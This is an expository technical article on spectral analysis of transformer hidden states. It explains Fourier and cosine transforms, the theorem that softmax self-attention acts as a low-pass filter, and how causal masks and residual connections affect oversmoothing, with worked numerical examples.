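# Frequency Analysis of Transformer Hidden States: Self-Attention as a Low-Pass Filter and the Concentration of Energy Across Layers

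## Hidden states as signals along a sequence

Frequency analysis of transformer hidden states applies signal processing to a neural network's internal vectors. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models and many image models, cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a text and small square patches in an image. At every layer it computes one vector of numbers per token, called the token's hidden state. The values of a single coordinate of that vector, read in order from the first token to the last, form a signal, like a sound recording or a row of pixels. This signal can be written as a sum of slow and fast waves.

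Researchers have used this idea for different purposes. In *Language Through a Prism*, Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman (2020) separated slow from fast variation inside the language model BERT to see whether facts about single words and facts about whole documents vary at different speeds. In *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022) studied why image transformers stop improving as they get deeper. In *Fourier Transformer*, He, Yang and colleagues (2023) looked for redundancy that would let a model work on shorter sequences. The definitions they share require little more than sines, cosines and averages.

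### The hidden-state matrix and one layer

At a given layer, the hidden states of $N$ tokens form a matrix $X$ with $N$ rows and $d$ columns. Row $i$ is the hidden state of token $i$. Column $j$ is a channel, a signal made up of coordinate $j$ of each hidden state, in token order. BERT-Base has 768 channels, so an input of 512 tokens gives 768 signals, each 512 values long.

A transformer layer takes this matrix in and puts out another of the same shape. Its central part is self-attention, which begins by computing a table of weights, the attention matrix:

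$$A = \mathrm{softmax}(P), \qquad P = \frac{XW_Q\,(XW_K)^T}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Training sets the matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$. The product inside $P$ gives one score for each pair of tokens. The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides the result by the row's total, so the weights in each row are positive and add up to one. Multiplying $A$ by $X$ therefore replaces each token's hidden state with a weighted average of all the hidden states in the sequence. Another learned matrix, the value weights $W_V$, recombines the channels of that average to give the attention output, $AXW_V$. In practice, a layer runs several such attention heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and a final linear map combines their outputs.

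Around attention sit three other parts. In the version that Wang and colleagues analyse, a full layer is

$$X' = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(X)) + X, \qquad Y = \mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(X')) + X'$$

where MSA is the multi-head attention just described. The added $X$ and $X'$ are residual connections: the layer's input goes straight through, and attention only contributes a correction to it. LayerNorm is a normalization step that shifts and rescales each token's vector to a standard mean and spread before a learned adjustment. FFN is the feed-forward network, a small network that runs separately on every token. (BERT and its close relative RoBERTa normalize after the addition instead of before it.)

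Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. The other parts process each row of the matrix separately, so most of the analysis below concerns attention. Language models that write from left to right set the attention weights on later tokens to zero, so each token averages only over itself and earlier tokens.

### From a channel to its spectrum

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a channel $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_{N-1}$ as $N$ coefficients, one for each frequency bin $k$ from 0 to $N-1$. Lecture slides such as MIT's *Discrete Fourier Transform (I)* (2025) put a factor of $1/N$ in front. With $1/\sqrt{N}$ in its place, which keeps the bookkeeping of energy simple, the formula is

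$$c_k = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n\, e^{-2\pi i k n/N}$$

The exponential is shorthand for a cosine and a sine, $e^{-i\theta} = \cos\theta - i\sin\theta$, each completing $k$ cycles over the $N$ tokens. The coefficient $c_k$ is calculated by multiplying the channel by each wave token by token and adding up the products. If the channel rises and falls in step with the wave, the products mostly share a sign and the sum is large; otherwise they cancel. The coefficient is a complex number because it holds two results, one for the cosine and one for the sine. Only its squared size $|c_k|^2$ matters here, which is the two results squared and added.

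In a sequence of 512 tokens, bin 1 is a wave that repeats every 512 tokens, bin 2 is one that repeats every 256, and so on. The fastest wave that a sequence of separate values can hold flips sign at every step, +1, −1, +1, −1 (Yagle, 2005, *DFT*). It has a period of two tokens and lies in bin $N/2$. For a real-valued channel, each bin $N-k$ above $N/2$ has the same frequency and energy as bin $k$, so plots usually leave out these upper bins.

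Bin 0 contains the channel's constant component, which has no wave in it. Its coefficient is the sum of the channel's values divided by $\sqrt{N}$, and inverting the transform for this bin alone gives the channel's average, repeated at every token. Many papers call this the DC component, for direct current. Strang (1999) notes in *The Discrete Cosine Transform* that in an image, the same flat vector (1, 1, …, 1) is a constant grey. Subtracting the constant component from the channel leaves the non-constant component. This split takes only an average and a subtraction, so it doesn't require computing a Fourier transform. In matrix form, the two operations are $\frac{1}{N}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^T$ and $I - \frac{1}{N}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^T$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones.

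Wang and colleagues' main theorem is that repeated self-attention leaves only the constant component. They call every other component "high-frequency", including a wave that completes a single cycle over the entire input. Most engineers would call that wave low-frequency, as would most people who have measured spectra in language models.

The energy of a signal is the sum of its squared values. By Parseval's theorem it is also the sum of its squared coefficients:

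$$\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n^2 = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} |c_k|^2$$

The energy is the same either way because the values and the coefficients are coordinates of the same vector in two systems of perpendicular axes, and rotating the axes doesn't change a vector's length, as DSPRelated's *Normalized DFT Power Theorem* explains. So the energy can be divided among the bins with nothing lost or counted twice, and the power spectrum lists the amount in each bin. Other conventions change only a constant factor. With no factor in front of the transform, for example, the squared coefficients add up to $N$ times the energy, as in DSPRelated's *Rayleigh Energy Theorem (Parseval's Theorem)*.

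### Four tokens by hand

Take a channel with the values (3, 1, 3, 1). Its energy is 9 + 1 + 9 + 1 = 20. The average is 2, so the constant component is (2, 2, 2, 2), with energy 16, and the remainder is (1, −1, 1, −1), with energy 4. That remainder is exactly the fastest wave. The formula gives the same answer, and with four tokens it is easy to use, because the exponential only ever takes the values 1, −i, −1 and i:

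- $c_0 = (3+1+3+1)/2 = 4$
- $c_1 = (3-i-3+i)/2 = 0$
- $c_2 = (3-1+3-1)/2 = 2$
- $c_3 = (3+i-3-i)/2 = 0$

Squared, these are 16, 0, 4 and 0, and they add up to 20.

Swapping the second and third tokens gives (3, 3, 1, 1). The values are the same, so the average, the constant energy of 16 and the total energy of 20 don't change. But $c_2$ is now 0, while $c_1 = 1-i$ and $c_3 = 1+i$, with energy 2 each. Bins 1 and 3 represent the same frequency, one cycle per four tokens, so all 4 units of non-constant energy have moved from the fastest frequency to the slowest one above zero. Token order affects how fast a channel varies, but not how much.

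Most channels have some energy in every frequency bin. Yagle works through the example (24, 8, 12, 16), whose total energy is 1,040. Of this, 900 is in the constant component, 104 in the slow wave and 36 in the fast one.

A more direct measure of how fast a signal varies is the sum of the squared jumps between neighbouring tokens, including the jump from the last token back to the first. The signal (3, 1, 3, 1) has four jumps of size 2, for a total of 16, while (3, 3, 1, 1) has two, for a total of 8. Strang derives the Fourier waves from this sort of differencing. Each wave is an eigenvector of a "second difference" matrix, which means the matrix only rescales it, by a factor of $2 - 2\cos(2\pi k/N)$. On four tokens, that factor is 0 for the constant, 2 for the slow wave and 4 for the fast one. Multiplying the 4 units of energy in the fast wave by 4, or the 4 units in the slow wave by 2,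 gives the same totals of 16 and 8. Frequency therefore depends on which tokens count as neighbours. Some researchers use graph frequency, which counts jumps between tokens that attention links, wherever they are in the text.

### The cosine transform

That jump from the last token back to the first is an awkward feature of the Fourier transform. The transform treats the sequence as if it repeated forever, end joined to start. A text doesn't do that, and if a channel ends at a different level from where it began, the join is a sudden step that takes fast waves to build. The remedy in MIT's *Discrete Cosine Transform* (2025) is to follow the sequence with its own mirror image before repeating it, so that the ends meet at the same height. The result needs only cosines and gives only real numbers. In the scaling that conserves energy, which He and colleagues use, the coefficients are

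$$b_k = a_k \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} \cos\!\left(\pi k \cdot \frac{n+\tfrac12}{N}\right) x_n, \qquad a_0 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}, \quad a_k = \sqrt{\frac{2}{N}} \text{ for } k \geq 1$$

The steadily rising channel (1, 2, 3, 4) shows the difference between the two transforms. It has 5 units of non-constant energy. The Fourier transform assigns 1 unit to the fastest bin, entirely because of the drop from 4 back to 1 where the sequence wraps around. The cosine transform assigns 4.97 units to its slowest non-zero bin and 0.03 to its fastest.

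The cosine transform is no cure-all, though, as the two example channels show. These are the energies in each bin:

| Channel | Transform | Bin 0 | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 3, 1) | Fourier | 16 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| (3, 3, 1, 1) | Fourier | 16 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (3, 1, 3, 1) | Cosine | 16 | 0.59 | 0 | 3.41 |
| (3, 3, 1, 1) | Cosine | 16 | 3.41 | 0 | 0.59 |

In the cosine rows, bin 1 has the lowest nonzero frequency and bin 3 the highest. Neither channel exactly matches one of the available cosines, so each channel's energy spreads over two bins. Energy also spreads in the Fourier transform when a wave doesn't complete a whole number of cycles over the sequence. On 64 tokens, a cosine with one full cycle appears only in bin 1 and its mirror bin, but a cosine with one and a half cycles produces large coefficients in many bins, which MIT calls smearing. A little energy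 in a high bin is therefore weak evidence that anything in the channel changes fast.

The bins also have different meanings in the two transforms. Fourier bin $k$ completes $k$ cycles over the sequence, while cosine bin $k$ completes half as many, so the cosine bin's period is $2N/k$ tokens. Tamkin and colleagues give a period of 32 tokens for index 8 on a 512-token input, but their own formula gives 128, and the other periods they list are too short by the same factor of four. They list periods of one to two tokens for their highest band, although the shortest possible period is two tokens. By the formula, that band runs from about two tokens to about eight. The filters are unaffected because the experiments select bins by index, but the labels that tie each band to a word, a clause or a sentence need some care.

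### What averaging does to the energy

Attention takes a weighted average of the tokens' values. In the four-token channel, suppose every token has a score of 1.61 (the natural logarithm of 5) with itself and 0 with each of the others. The softmax then gives each token a weight of 5/8 on its own value and 1/8 on each of the other three, which moves every value halfway toward the mean.

The sequence (3, 1, 3, 1) becomes (2.5, 1.5, 2.5, 1.5). The average is still 2 and the constant component's energy is still 16. The non-constant component has shrunk to (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5), and its energy has fallen from 4 to 1. Halving a wave's height quarters its energy, so a second round with the same weights leaves 0.25 and a third leaves about 0.06.

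The slow channel (3, 3, 1, 1) becomes (2.5, 2.5, 1.5, 1.5), so its non-constant energy also falls from 4 to 1. Averaging toward the mean of the whole sequence weakens every non-constant wave equally, whatever its speed. In a second scheme, each token keeps half of its own value and takes a quarter of each neighbour's, with the ends of the sequence joined. This turns (3, 1, 3, 1) into (2, 2, 2, 2) in one step, while (3, 3, 1, 1) keeps 1 of its 4 units of non-constant energy. The second scheme is a low-pass filter in the ordinary sense, an operation that keeps slow variation and weakens fast variation. The first is a low-pass filter only under the narrower definition of Wang and colleagues, which requires the non-constant component to vanish relative to the constant one as the operation is repeated indefinitely.

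The same caution applies to shares of energy, because the low-frequency share can rise either when the variation between tokens shrinks or when their constant component grows. One round of averaging raises the constant share of (3, 1, 3, 1) from 80% to 94% by shrinking the variation. Adding 10 to every token of the original sequence raises it to over 99%, although the differences between tokens stay the same.

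A feed-forward network never mixes tokens, but it can still create fast variation along the sequence, so not every part of a layer pushes the signal toward a constant. Many feed-forward networks contain a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. This step turns (1, 0, −1, 0), a pure slow wave, into (1, 0, 0, 0), a single spike whose energy the Fourier transform divides equally among all four bins.

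Each layer has hundreds of channels, so a published spectrum is nearly always an average. He and colleagues ran a Fourier transform along each channel of RoBERTa separately, took the magnitude $|c_k|$ of each coefficient, and averaged over all the channels of a layer and over many texts. They plot magnitude rather than energy, which is its square, so for a single channel a tenfold difference in magnitude between two bins is a hundredfold difference in energy. Squaring also gives more weight to channels with large values. A channel whose values are ten times larger than another's contributes a hundred times the energy, and a few such channels can determine the shape of a whole layer's spectrum.

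### Other meanings of "frequency"

"Frequency" and "spectrum" also have other meanings in this literature. Word frequency is how often a word occurs in a body of text. Many language models encode position by rotating pairs of query and key coordinates through an angle that grows with the token's place in the sequence, and each pair has its own rotation frequency. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026), in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, found that training concentrates energy in the low rotation frequencies. Their result concerns how attention scores vary with the distance between tokens, not the frequencies of hidden states. The Fourier features that Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) identified in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* are periodic over the values of numbers, so a component with period 2 favours every even answer, wherever it appears in the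 text. Researchers also often use "the spectrum of an attention matrix" to mean its singular values, which measure how many independent patterns the matrix contains. Shuffling the rows of a matrix doesn't change its singular values, whereas swapping two tokens in the example above moved all the non-constant energy from one end of the frequency spectrum to the other.

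## Why repeated self-attention removes variation between tokens

Deeper image transformers can perform worse than shallower ones. In one comparison, a plain 32-layer model fell behind a 24-layer one. Wang and colleagues base their explanation on a theorem that repeatedly applying the same attention matrix to a signal makes the differences between tokens fade until only a constant remains. The proof uses two properties of softmax and one classical theorem about positive matrices, and it is sound apart from a small exception. The result is usually summarized as "self-attention is a low-pass filter", which is a much broader claim than the theorem.

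### The theorem and its proof

Write $\mathcal{DC}[z]$ for the constant component of a signal $z$, $\mathcal{HC}[z]$ for its non-constant component, and $\|\cdot\|$ for the square root of a signal's energy. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, an operation $f$ on signals is a low-pass filter if, for every signal $z$,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \frac{\|\mathcal{HC}[f^t(z)]\|}{\|\mathcal{DC}[f^t(z)]\|} = 0$$

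where $f^t$ means applying $f$ a total of $t$ times. The theorem is that multiplication by $A = \mathrm{softmax}(P)$ has this property for any table of scores $P$. Nothing in the proof depends on how a model computes the scores, so the result also covers attention based on, say, the distance between two tokens' vectors.

After softmax, every attention weight is positive and each row of the attention matrix $A$ sums to one. If all tokens hold the same value, their weighted average is that value, so attention leaves a constant signal unchanged. In matrix terms, $A\mathbf{1} = \mathbf{1}$, so the constant vector is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.

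The Perron–Frobenius theorem supplies the last step. A matrix with only positive entries has one eigenvalue that exceeds all the others in absolute value, and only that eigenvalue has an eigenvector with all-positive entries. The constant vector has all-positive entries, so the largest eigenvalue is 1 and every other eigenvalue $\lambda$ is smaller than 1 in absolute value. After $t$ passes, the parts of the signal that belong to those other eigenvalues carry factors of $\lambda^t$, which go to zero. (Some matrices have too few eigenvectors for this description. They produce extra factors that grow like a power of $t$, but $\lambda^t$ shrinks faster.)

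The same result follows without eigenvalues. Suppose the smallest weight in the $N \times N$ attention matrix is $\varepsilon$. Each token's new value is then $\varepsilon$ times the sum of all the old values, which is the same for every token, plus a remainder with total weight $1 - N\varepsilon$. Only the remainder can differ between tokens, so each pass shrinks the gap between the largest and smallest values to at most $1 - N\varepsilon$ of its former size. In the earlier four-token example, with weights of 5/8 and 1/8, $N\varepsilon$ is 1/2 and the gap halves with each pass.

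The constant that remains is a weighted average of the original values, usually with unequal weights. Suppose token 1 gives weight 0.9 to itself and 0.1 to token 2, while token 2 gives 0.3 to token 1 and 0.7 to itself. The signal (0, 4) becomes (0.4, 2.8), then (0.64, 2.08), and approaches (1, 1), although its plain average was 2. Token 1 receives more attention, so its original value has a weight of three quarters in the result. Wang and colleagues describe this as a Markov chain, a process that jumps at random from state to state. If the attention weights are the probabilities of jumping from one token to another, the chain settles into fixed long-run probabilities $\pi$, here (0.75, 0.25), and $A^t$ approaches $\mathbf{1}\pi^T$. Repeated attention therefore removes variation from a signal and cannot add any to one that is already constant.

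The exception is signals whose $\pi$-weighted average is zero. With the symmetric weights of 5/8 and 1/8, the signal (1, −1, 1, −1) halves at every pass and its constant component stays at zero, so the ratio in the definition has a zero denominator. The published proof doesn't cover this case because one line uses the energy of the original signal when it should use the energy of the filtered signal. The error is minor because the variation still goes to zero.

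### Token order plays no part

The theorem does not depend on the order of the tokens. It compares only the constant and non-constant energies, and swapping tokens in the earlier example changed neither. Its premises also still hold after a shuffle, because when the rows and columns of the attention matrix are reordered to match, the weights are still positive and each row still sums to one. Wang and colleagues rely on this when they use a one-dimensional transform for image patches, which lie on a two-dimensional grid. They explain in a footnote that the constant component is the same either way.

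The theorem therefore does not distinguish slow waves from fast ones, and some attention matrices remove the slow waves first. In a ring of four tokens, for example, each token might give weight 0.4 to itself, 0.4 to the token two places away and 0.1 to each neighbour. Softmax produces these weights from scores of 1.39 and 0. All the weights are positive, so the theorem applies. One pass turns the slow signal (3, 3, 1, 1) into (2, 2, 2, 2), while the fast signal (3, 1, 3, 1) becomes (2.6, 1.4, 2.6, 1.4) and keeps 36% of its non-constant energy. After one pass, any remaining variation in any signal is in the fastest bin. A head that linked every second token, as might happen in a list where words and commas alternate, would act somewhat like this.

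This matrix treats every position alike, so it multiplies each frequency bin by its own factor, here 1, 0, 0.6 and 0. Most attention matrices treat positions differently and move energy between bins, so no single factor gives the amount of a given frequency that remains.

Later papers have restated the theorem with a wider low-frequency group, which does not make it stronger. Shin, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *An Attentive Inductive Bias for Sequential Recommendation beyond the Self-Attention*, study models that predict a customer's next purchase from earlier ones. They group the $c$ lowest frequency bins as "low" and the rest as "high", and state that repeated attention drives the ratio of high to low toward zero. Wi, Choi and Park (2025), in *Learning Advanced Self-Attention for Linear Transformers in the Singular Value Domain*, state the same result for any softmax matrix. The ratio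 shrinks because the low group includes the constant component, and everything else becomes negligible beside it. It would also go to zero if the "low" group consisted of the constant component and the highest frequency.

Shin and colleagues identify low frequencies with a customer's lasting tastes and high frequencies with sudden new interests, and worry that attention preserves the first at the expense of the second. The theorem doesn't support this concern, since a slowly changing taste is also variation and also disappears. Their plot of the attention spectrum for a model trained on the LastFM dataset does show a concentration at low frequencies, but this is evidence only about that model. A differently trained model could behave otherwise without contradicting any theorem.

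### One pass can increase variation

The theorem describes what happens after many passes, but a single pass can make tokens less alike. For example, suppose token 2 of 16 has the value −1 and all the others have the value 1. If the first eight tokens attend only to token 1 and the last eight only to token 2, the pass produces eight tokens with the value 1 and eight with the value −1.

| | Values | Constant energy | Non-constant energy |
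|---|---|---|---|
| Start | fifteen 1s, one −1 | 12.25 | 3.75 |
| After one pass | eight 1s, then eight −1s | 0 | 16 |
| After two passes | sixteen 1s | 16 | 0 |

The first pass more than quadruples the non-constant energy and removes the constant component. The second pass makes all the tokens equal, because tokens 1 and 2 are both among the first eight and hold the same value after the first pass.

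Softmax weights can't be exactly zero, but they can be arbitrarily close to it. A score advantage of about 7.3 gives the favoured token a weight of 0.99 and leaves 0.01 spread over the other fifteen. With these weights, the non-constant energy rises from 3.75 to 15.66 and then falls to zero.

This is consistent with the argument about the gap between the largest and smallest values, because that gap is 2 at the start and never increases. The first pass changes how many tokens have each value, from one and fifteen to eight and eight. Both the energy and the spectrum depend on those counts. At the start, the single −1 puts 0.25 units of energy in each of the 15 non-constant Fourier bins. After one pass, 82% of the 16 units are in bin 1 and its mirror bin, which represent the slowest non-constant wave. If the two groups had alternated along the sequence instead of forming two blocks, the first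 pass would have put all 16 units in the fastest bin.

Wang and colleagues also give a bound on what one attention layer can do:

$$\|\mathcal{HC}[AXW_V]\|_F \;\leq\; \sqrt{\frac{N e^{2\alpha}}{e^{2\alpha}+N-1}}\;\|W_V\|_2\,\|\mathcal{HC}[X]\|_F$$

Here $\alpha$ is the largest score in absolute value, $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the energy summed over all channels, and $\|W_V\|_2$ is the most that the value weights can stretch a vector. The proof first drops the constant component, which attention can't turn into variation. $A$ can stretch what is left by at most the square root of its largest column sum. A column sum is the total attention that one token receives from all tokens, including itself. Each column has $N$ weights, and none can exceed $e^{2\alpha}/(e^{2\alpha}+N-1)$, so the column sum is at most $N$ times this bound.

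The square root in the bound is 1 when all scores are zero, and it rises toward $\sqrt{N}$ as the scores grow. For 512 tokens it is 2.7 at $\alpha = 1$ and 22.4 at $\alpha = 5$, close to the ceiling of 22.6. Because it is never below 1, the bound can't prove that attention weights reduce variation, and any reduction it guarantees must come from the value weights. If $\|W_V\|_2$ is below $1/\sqrt{N}$, or 0.044 for 512 tokens, the non-constant component must shrink, however the tokens attend to one another. When all scores are zero, every token receives the same average and the variation disappears in a single pass, but the bound still allows all of it to remain.

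A more careful analysis would improve the bound only a little. If the non-constant energy is $E$, the squared gap between the largest and smallest values is at most $2E$. Attention can't widen this gap, and $N$ values within a gap $g$ have a non-constant energy of at most $Ng^2/4$. One pass therefore multiplies the non-constant energy by at most $N/2$, and its square root by at most $\sqrt{N/2}$. The 16-token arrangement reaches this limit with the signal (1, −1, 0, …, 0), whose non-constant energy rises from 2 to 16.

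Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas argued in 2021 that pure attention drives token vectors together doubly exponentially, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially with depth. Wang and colleagues found that the preprint they examined relied on an unstated assumption that the relevant score terms never differ by more than 1, and Dong and colleagues confirmed this to them. Wang and colleagues also gave a counterexample to one inequality in the proof. Their own theorem makes no assumption about the scores, but it gives only a much slower, exponential rate.

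### When every layer has its own attention matrix

A transformer computes a new attention matrix at each layer, from new hidden states and with different learned weights, rather than reusing the same one. Wang and colleagues show in a corollary that if $A_1, \dots, A_L$ are all softmax matrices, their product is also a low-pass filter. A product of matrices with positive entries and rows that sum to one has the same two properties, so the theorem applies to the product.

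The paper defines a low-pass filter as one that removes variation when applied repeatedly. The corollary covers a network of $L$ layers whose output is fed back in as input endlessly, so that it passes through the same $L$ matrices each time. But the claim about depth concerns an infinite sequence of different matrices, for which the conclusion can fail.

Some variation can survive repeated self-attention, most simply if attention weakens fast enough with depth. Suppose layer $k$ moves every token a fraction $\lambda_k$ of the way toward the mean. If $\lambda_k = 1/(k+1)^2$, the layers multiply the amplitude of the variation by 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on. The product of these factors is 1/2, so a quarter of the non-constant energy survives an unlimited number of layers. If instead $\lambda_k = 1/(k+1)$, the factors are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, their product is zero, and all the variation disappears.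 The outcomes differ because the fractions $\lambda_k$ have a finite sum in the first case but not in the second. Softmax can produce the first series. With four tokens, each token needs a score with itself of 2.6 in layer 1, 6.2 in layer 10 and 10.6 in layer 100, and a score of zero with the others.

Variation can also persist when the matrices are far from the identity. Call the 16-token arrangement above $A$. In a second arrangement, $B$, token 2 attends to token 16 and every other token attends to token 1. Applying either arrangement twice makes all tokens equal. But if they alternate, $A$ turns (1, −1, 1, …, 1) into eight 1s and eight −1s, and $B$ turns that back into (1, −1, 1, …, 1). With real softmax weights, each layer removes a little of the variation, but it never decays to zero if the small leftover weights shrink fast enough from layer to layer. Both matrices have a single eigenvalue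 of 1 and otherwise only zeros, so the eigenvalues of individual layers aren't enough to determine whether the layers together remove variation.

Mathematicians studied such products before transformers existed, as a model of how people reach agreement. In Touri and Nedić (2011), *On Backward Product of Stochastic Matrices*, each person's opinion is a number, which they replace at every meeting with a weighted average of everyone's opinions. The weights may change between meetings. For the group to agree whatever its initial opinions, the weight that any subgroup and the rest of the group give each other must add up to infinity over time. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because two people who start with different opinions and swap them at every meeting satisfy it but never agree. In the series with $\lambda_k = 1/(k+1)^2$, the exchanged weight has a finite total, so it fails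 this condition.

A valid result for networks has to keep the attention weights from approaching zero. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2023) do this in *Demystifying Oversmoothing in Attention-Based Graph Neural Networks* for networks that pass information along the links of a graph, with transformers as the case where every token is linked to every other. They assume that the products of the layers' weight matrices stay within fixed limits. This bounds the hidden states and therefore the attention scores, so every attention weight on a link, at every layer, is at least some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. They then prove that all vectors converge exponentially to a common one. Their proof replaces eigenvalues with the joint spectral radius, which is the fastest long-run growth that any sequence of matrices from a given set can produce.

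For full attention without value weights, the argument about the gap leads to the same conclusion, since every layer shrinks the gap to at most $1 - N\varepsilon$ of its size. But this guarantee can be weak. If all scores lie between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, every weight is at least $e^{-2\alpha}/N$, so at most $1 - e^{-2\alpha}$ of the gap remains after each layer. At $\alpha = 1$, at most about 17% of the gap remains after 12 layers. At $\alpha = 5$, the guaranteed loss is less than half a percent even after 100 layers. The actual loss may be far larger, but it then depends on the attention pattern, which the theorems do not specify.

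### What a causal mask changes

Left-to-right language models use a causal mask, which sets each token's attention weights on later tokens to zero. The version of the Perron–Frobenius theorem used in the proof requires every weight to be positive, so it does not apply to these models. Repeated self-attention still removes the variation between tokens, but the tokens converge to the first token's value instead of a mixture of all tokens' values.

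If we ignore the value weights, token 1 never changes, because it can attend only to itself. In each layer, every other token gives token 1 a weight of at least $\varepsilon > 0$. Every token's new value therefore includes at least a share $\varepsilon$ of token 1's value, so the gap between the largest and smallest values shrinks to at most $1-\varepsilon$ times its previous size. Over many layers, all the tokens converge to token 1's value.

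Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, use a two-token example in which the second token divides its attention equally between the first and itself. The signal (3, 1) becomes (3, 2), then (3, 2.5), and the gap between the tokens halves each time.

With more tokens, the first one gains influence indirectly as well. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, analyses uniform causal attention, where token $i$ gives weight $1/i$ to itself and to each earlier token. This is roughly how an untrained model behaves, because its scores are all close to zero. The paper has an exact formula for how much each token contributes to the last one after $H$ layers. For the first of four tokens it reduces to

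$$1 - \frac{3}{2^H} + \frac{3}{3^H} - \frac{1}{4^H}$$

which is 25% after one layer, 52% after two, 92% after five and 99.7% after ten. The weight that the last token gives the first is 25% in every layer. The rest of the influence arrives through tokens 2 and 3, which have themselves been absorbing token 1. On the signal (3, 1, 3, 1), the first pass gives (3, 2, 2.33, 2) and the second gives (3, 2.5, 2.44, 2.33). All four values approach 3, and the energy of the constant component rises from 16 toward 36.

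Longer sequences need only slightly more layers, because when a token's content is traced back through uniform causal averaging, each layer halves the average distance between its source and token 1. In a 512-token text, the first token therefore supplies at least 87% of the last token's content after 12 layers, and over 99.99% after 24.

Learned attention isn't uniform, and it changes with the input. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under a causal mask, tokens still converge to the first one in a network of attention layers alone, provided that the query and key weights and the products of the value weights stay within fixed limits. After $t$ layers, token $j$ contributes at most $C(1-(j-1)\varepsilon)^t$ to any token, for some constant $C$, so the bound falls faster for tokens further from the start. If each token sees only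 a window of $w$ recent tokens, the sequence still converges to the first token, but more slowly, because that token's influence needs about $(N-1)/(w-1)$ layers to reach the end of a sequence of $N$ tokens. If every token can see the first $K$ tokens, the sequence converges to a mixture of those $K$, and each of them keeps some influence. Under all three masks, the tokens that keep their influence are those that every other token can attend to, directly or through intermediate tokens.

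In their 2024 paper, Wu and colleagues removed everything from BERT except the self-attention layers and ran it on 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts of 128 tokens each. They measured similarity between tokens by the size of the non-constant component, the same quantity as in the theorem of Wang and colleagues. This component shrank exponentially toward zero with a full mask, a causal mask and two kinds of window, though more slowly with the windows.

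A causal mask also makes token order matter again. Under uniform causal attention, each token's output is the average of the value vectors up to and including its own position. Token 101 averages the same vectors as token 100 plus one more, which moves the average by only 1/101 of the distance between the old average and the new vector. The output can therefore only change slowly late in a sequence, so this is also a low-pass filter in the signal-processing sense. The uniform weights cause the smoothing, since a causal head that attended only to the previous token would delay the signal by one position and leave its spectrum almost unchanged.

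Working language models don't turn every token into a copy of the first. One possible reason is that collapse would take far more layers than any real network has. Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (2024), in *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking*, treat depth as continuous time and keep every hidden state at length 1. They prove that when the value weights equal the identity, all tokens end up where the first token began, from almost any starting point and whatever the query and key weights are. (Yi (2026), in *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart*, constructs cases with other value weights where later tokens stay away from the first permanently.) In a simulation of 200 tokens by Karagodin and colleagues, however, seven clusters had formed by time 150 and hardly moved until at least time 500. Such clusters last longer when the softmax is sharper, and Karagodin and colleagues consider them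 more relevant to real networks than the eventual collapse.

The other reason is that real layers add attention's output to their input through the residual connection. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, model this by letting layer $t$ keep a share $1-\lambda_t$ of each token's own content and take a share $\lambda_t$ from attention. Under a causal mask and similar limits on the weights, they find that the outcome depends on whether the $\lambda_t$ add up to a finite total, as with the series of fractions above. If they do, every token keeps some of its own content at any depth. Otherwise everything collapses onto the first token, which happens even when attention's share is small but the same at every layer.

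## What residual connections and value weights change

The low-pass theorem covers only attention, but a full layer also has value weights and a residual connection. Wang and colleagues argue that the other parts of the layer only delay the loss of variation. Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024) reply in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing* that a residual connection can reverse the loss, depending on the signs of the value weights' eigenvalues. In trained models, however, attention still makes tokens more alike by most measures.

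### Three measures of oversmoothing

Oversmoothing is the growing similarity of token vectors with depth. Dovonon and colleagues sort the definitions in the literature into three.

The strictest condition is convergence to one vector, which is also the low-pass criterion that the ratio $\|\mathcal{HC}[X]\| / \|\mathcal{DC}[X]\|$ goes to zero. Squaring this ratio of norms gives the ratio of energies.

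The second is convergence of angles, in which the average cosine similarity over all pairs of tokens approaches 1. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

The third is rank collapse, in which every token vector becomes a multiple of one vector. Exact rank is a poor measure of this, because a tiny singular value counts as much as a large one. Dovonon and colleagues use the effective rank instead. If $\sigma_k$ are the singular values of the hidden-state matrix and $p_k$ is each one's share of their sum, the effective rank is

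$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, while values of 9 and 1 give 1.38.

If tokens converge to one vector, the angles between them also converge, which implies rank collapse. Neither implication works in reverse. The tokens $v$, $2v$ and $3v$ point in the same direction but differ in length, and the tokens $v$ and $-v$ form a rank-one matrix but point in opposite directions.

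### Attention without residual connections

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, studied networks made only of attention layers. Their central bound is that differences of size $r$ between tokens before a layer have size at most $c\,r^3$ after it, where $c$ depends on the weights. With $c = 1$, a difference of 0.1 falls to at most 0.001 after one layer and a billionth after two. After $L$ layers the exponent of $r$ is $3^L$, which is why the decay is called "doubly exponential".

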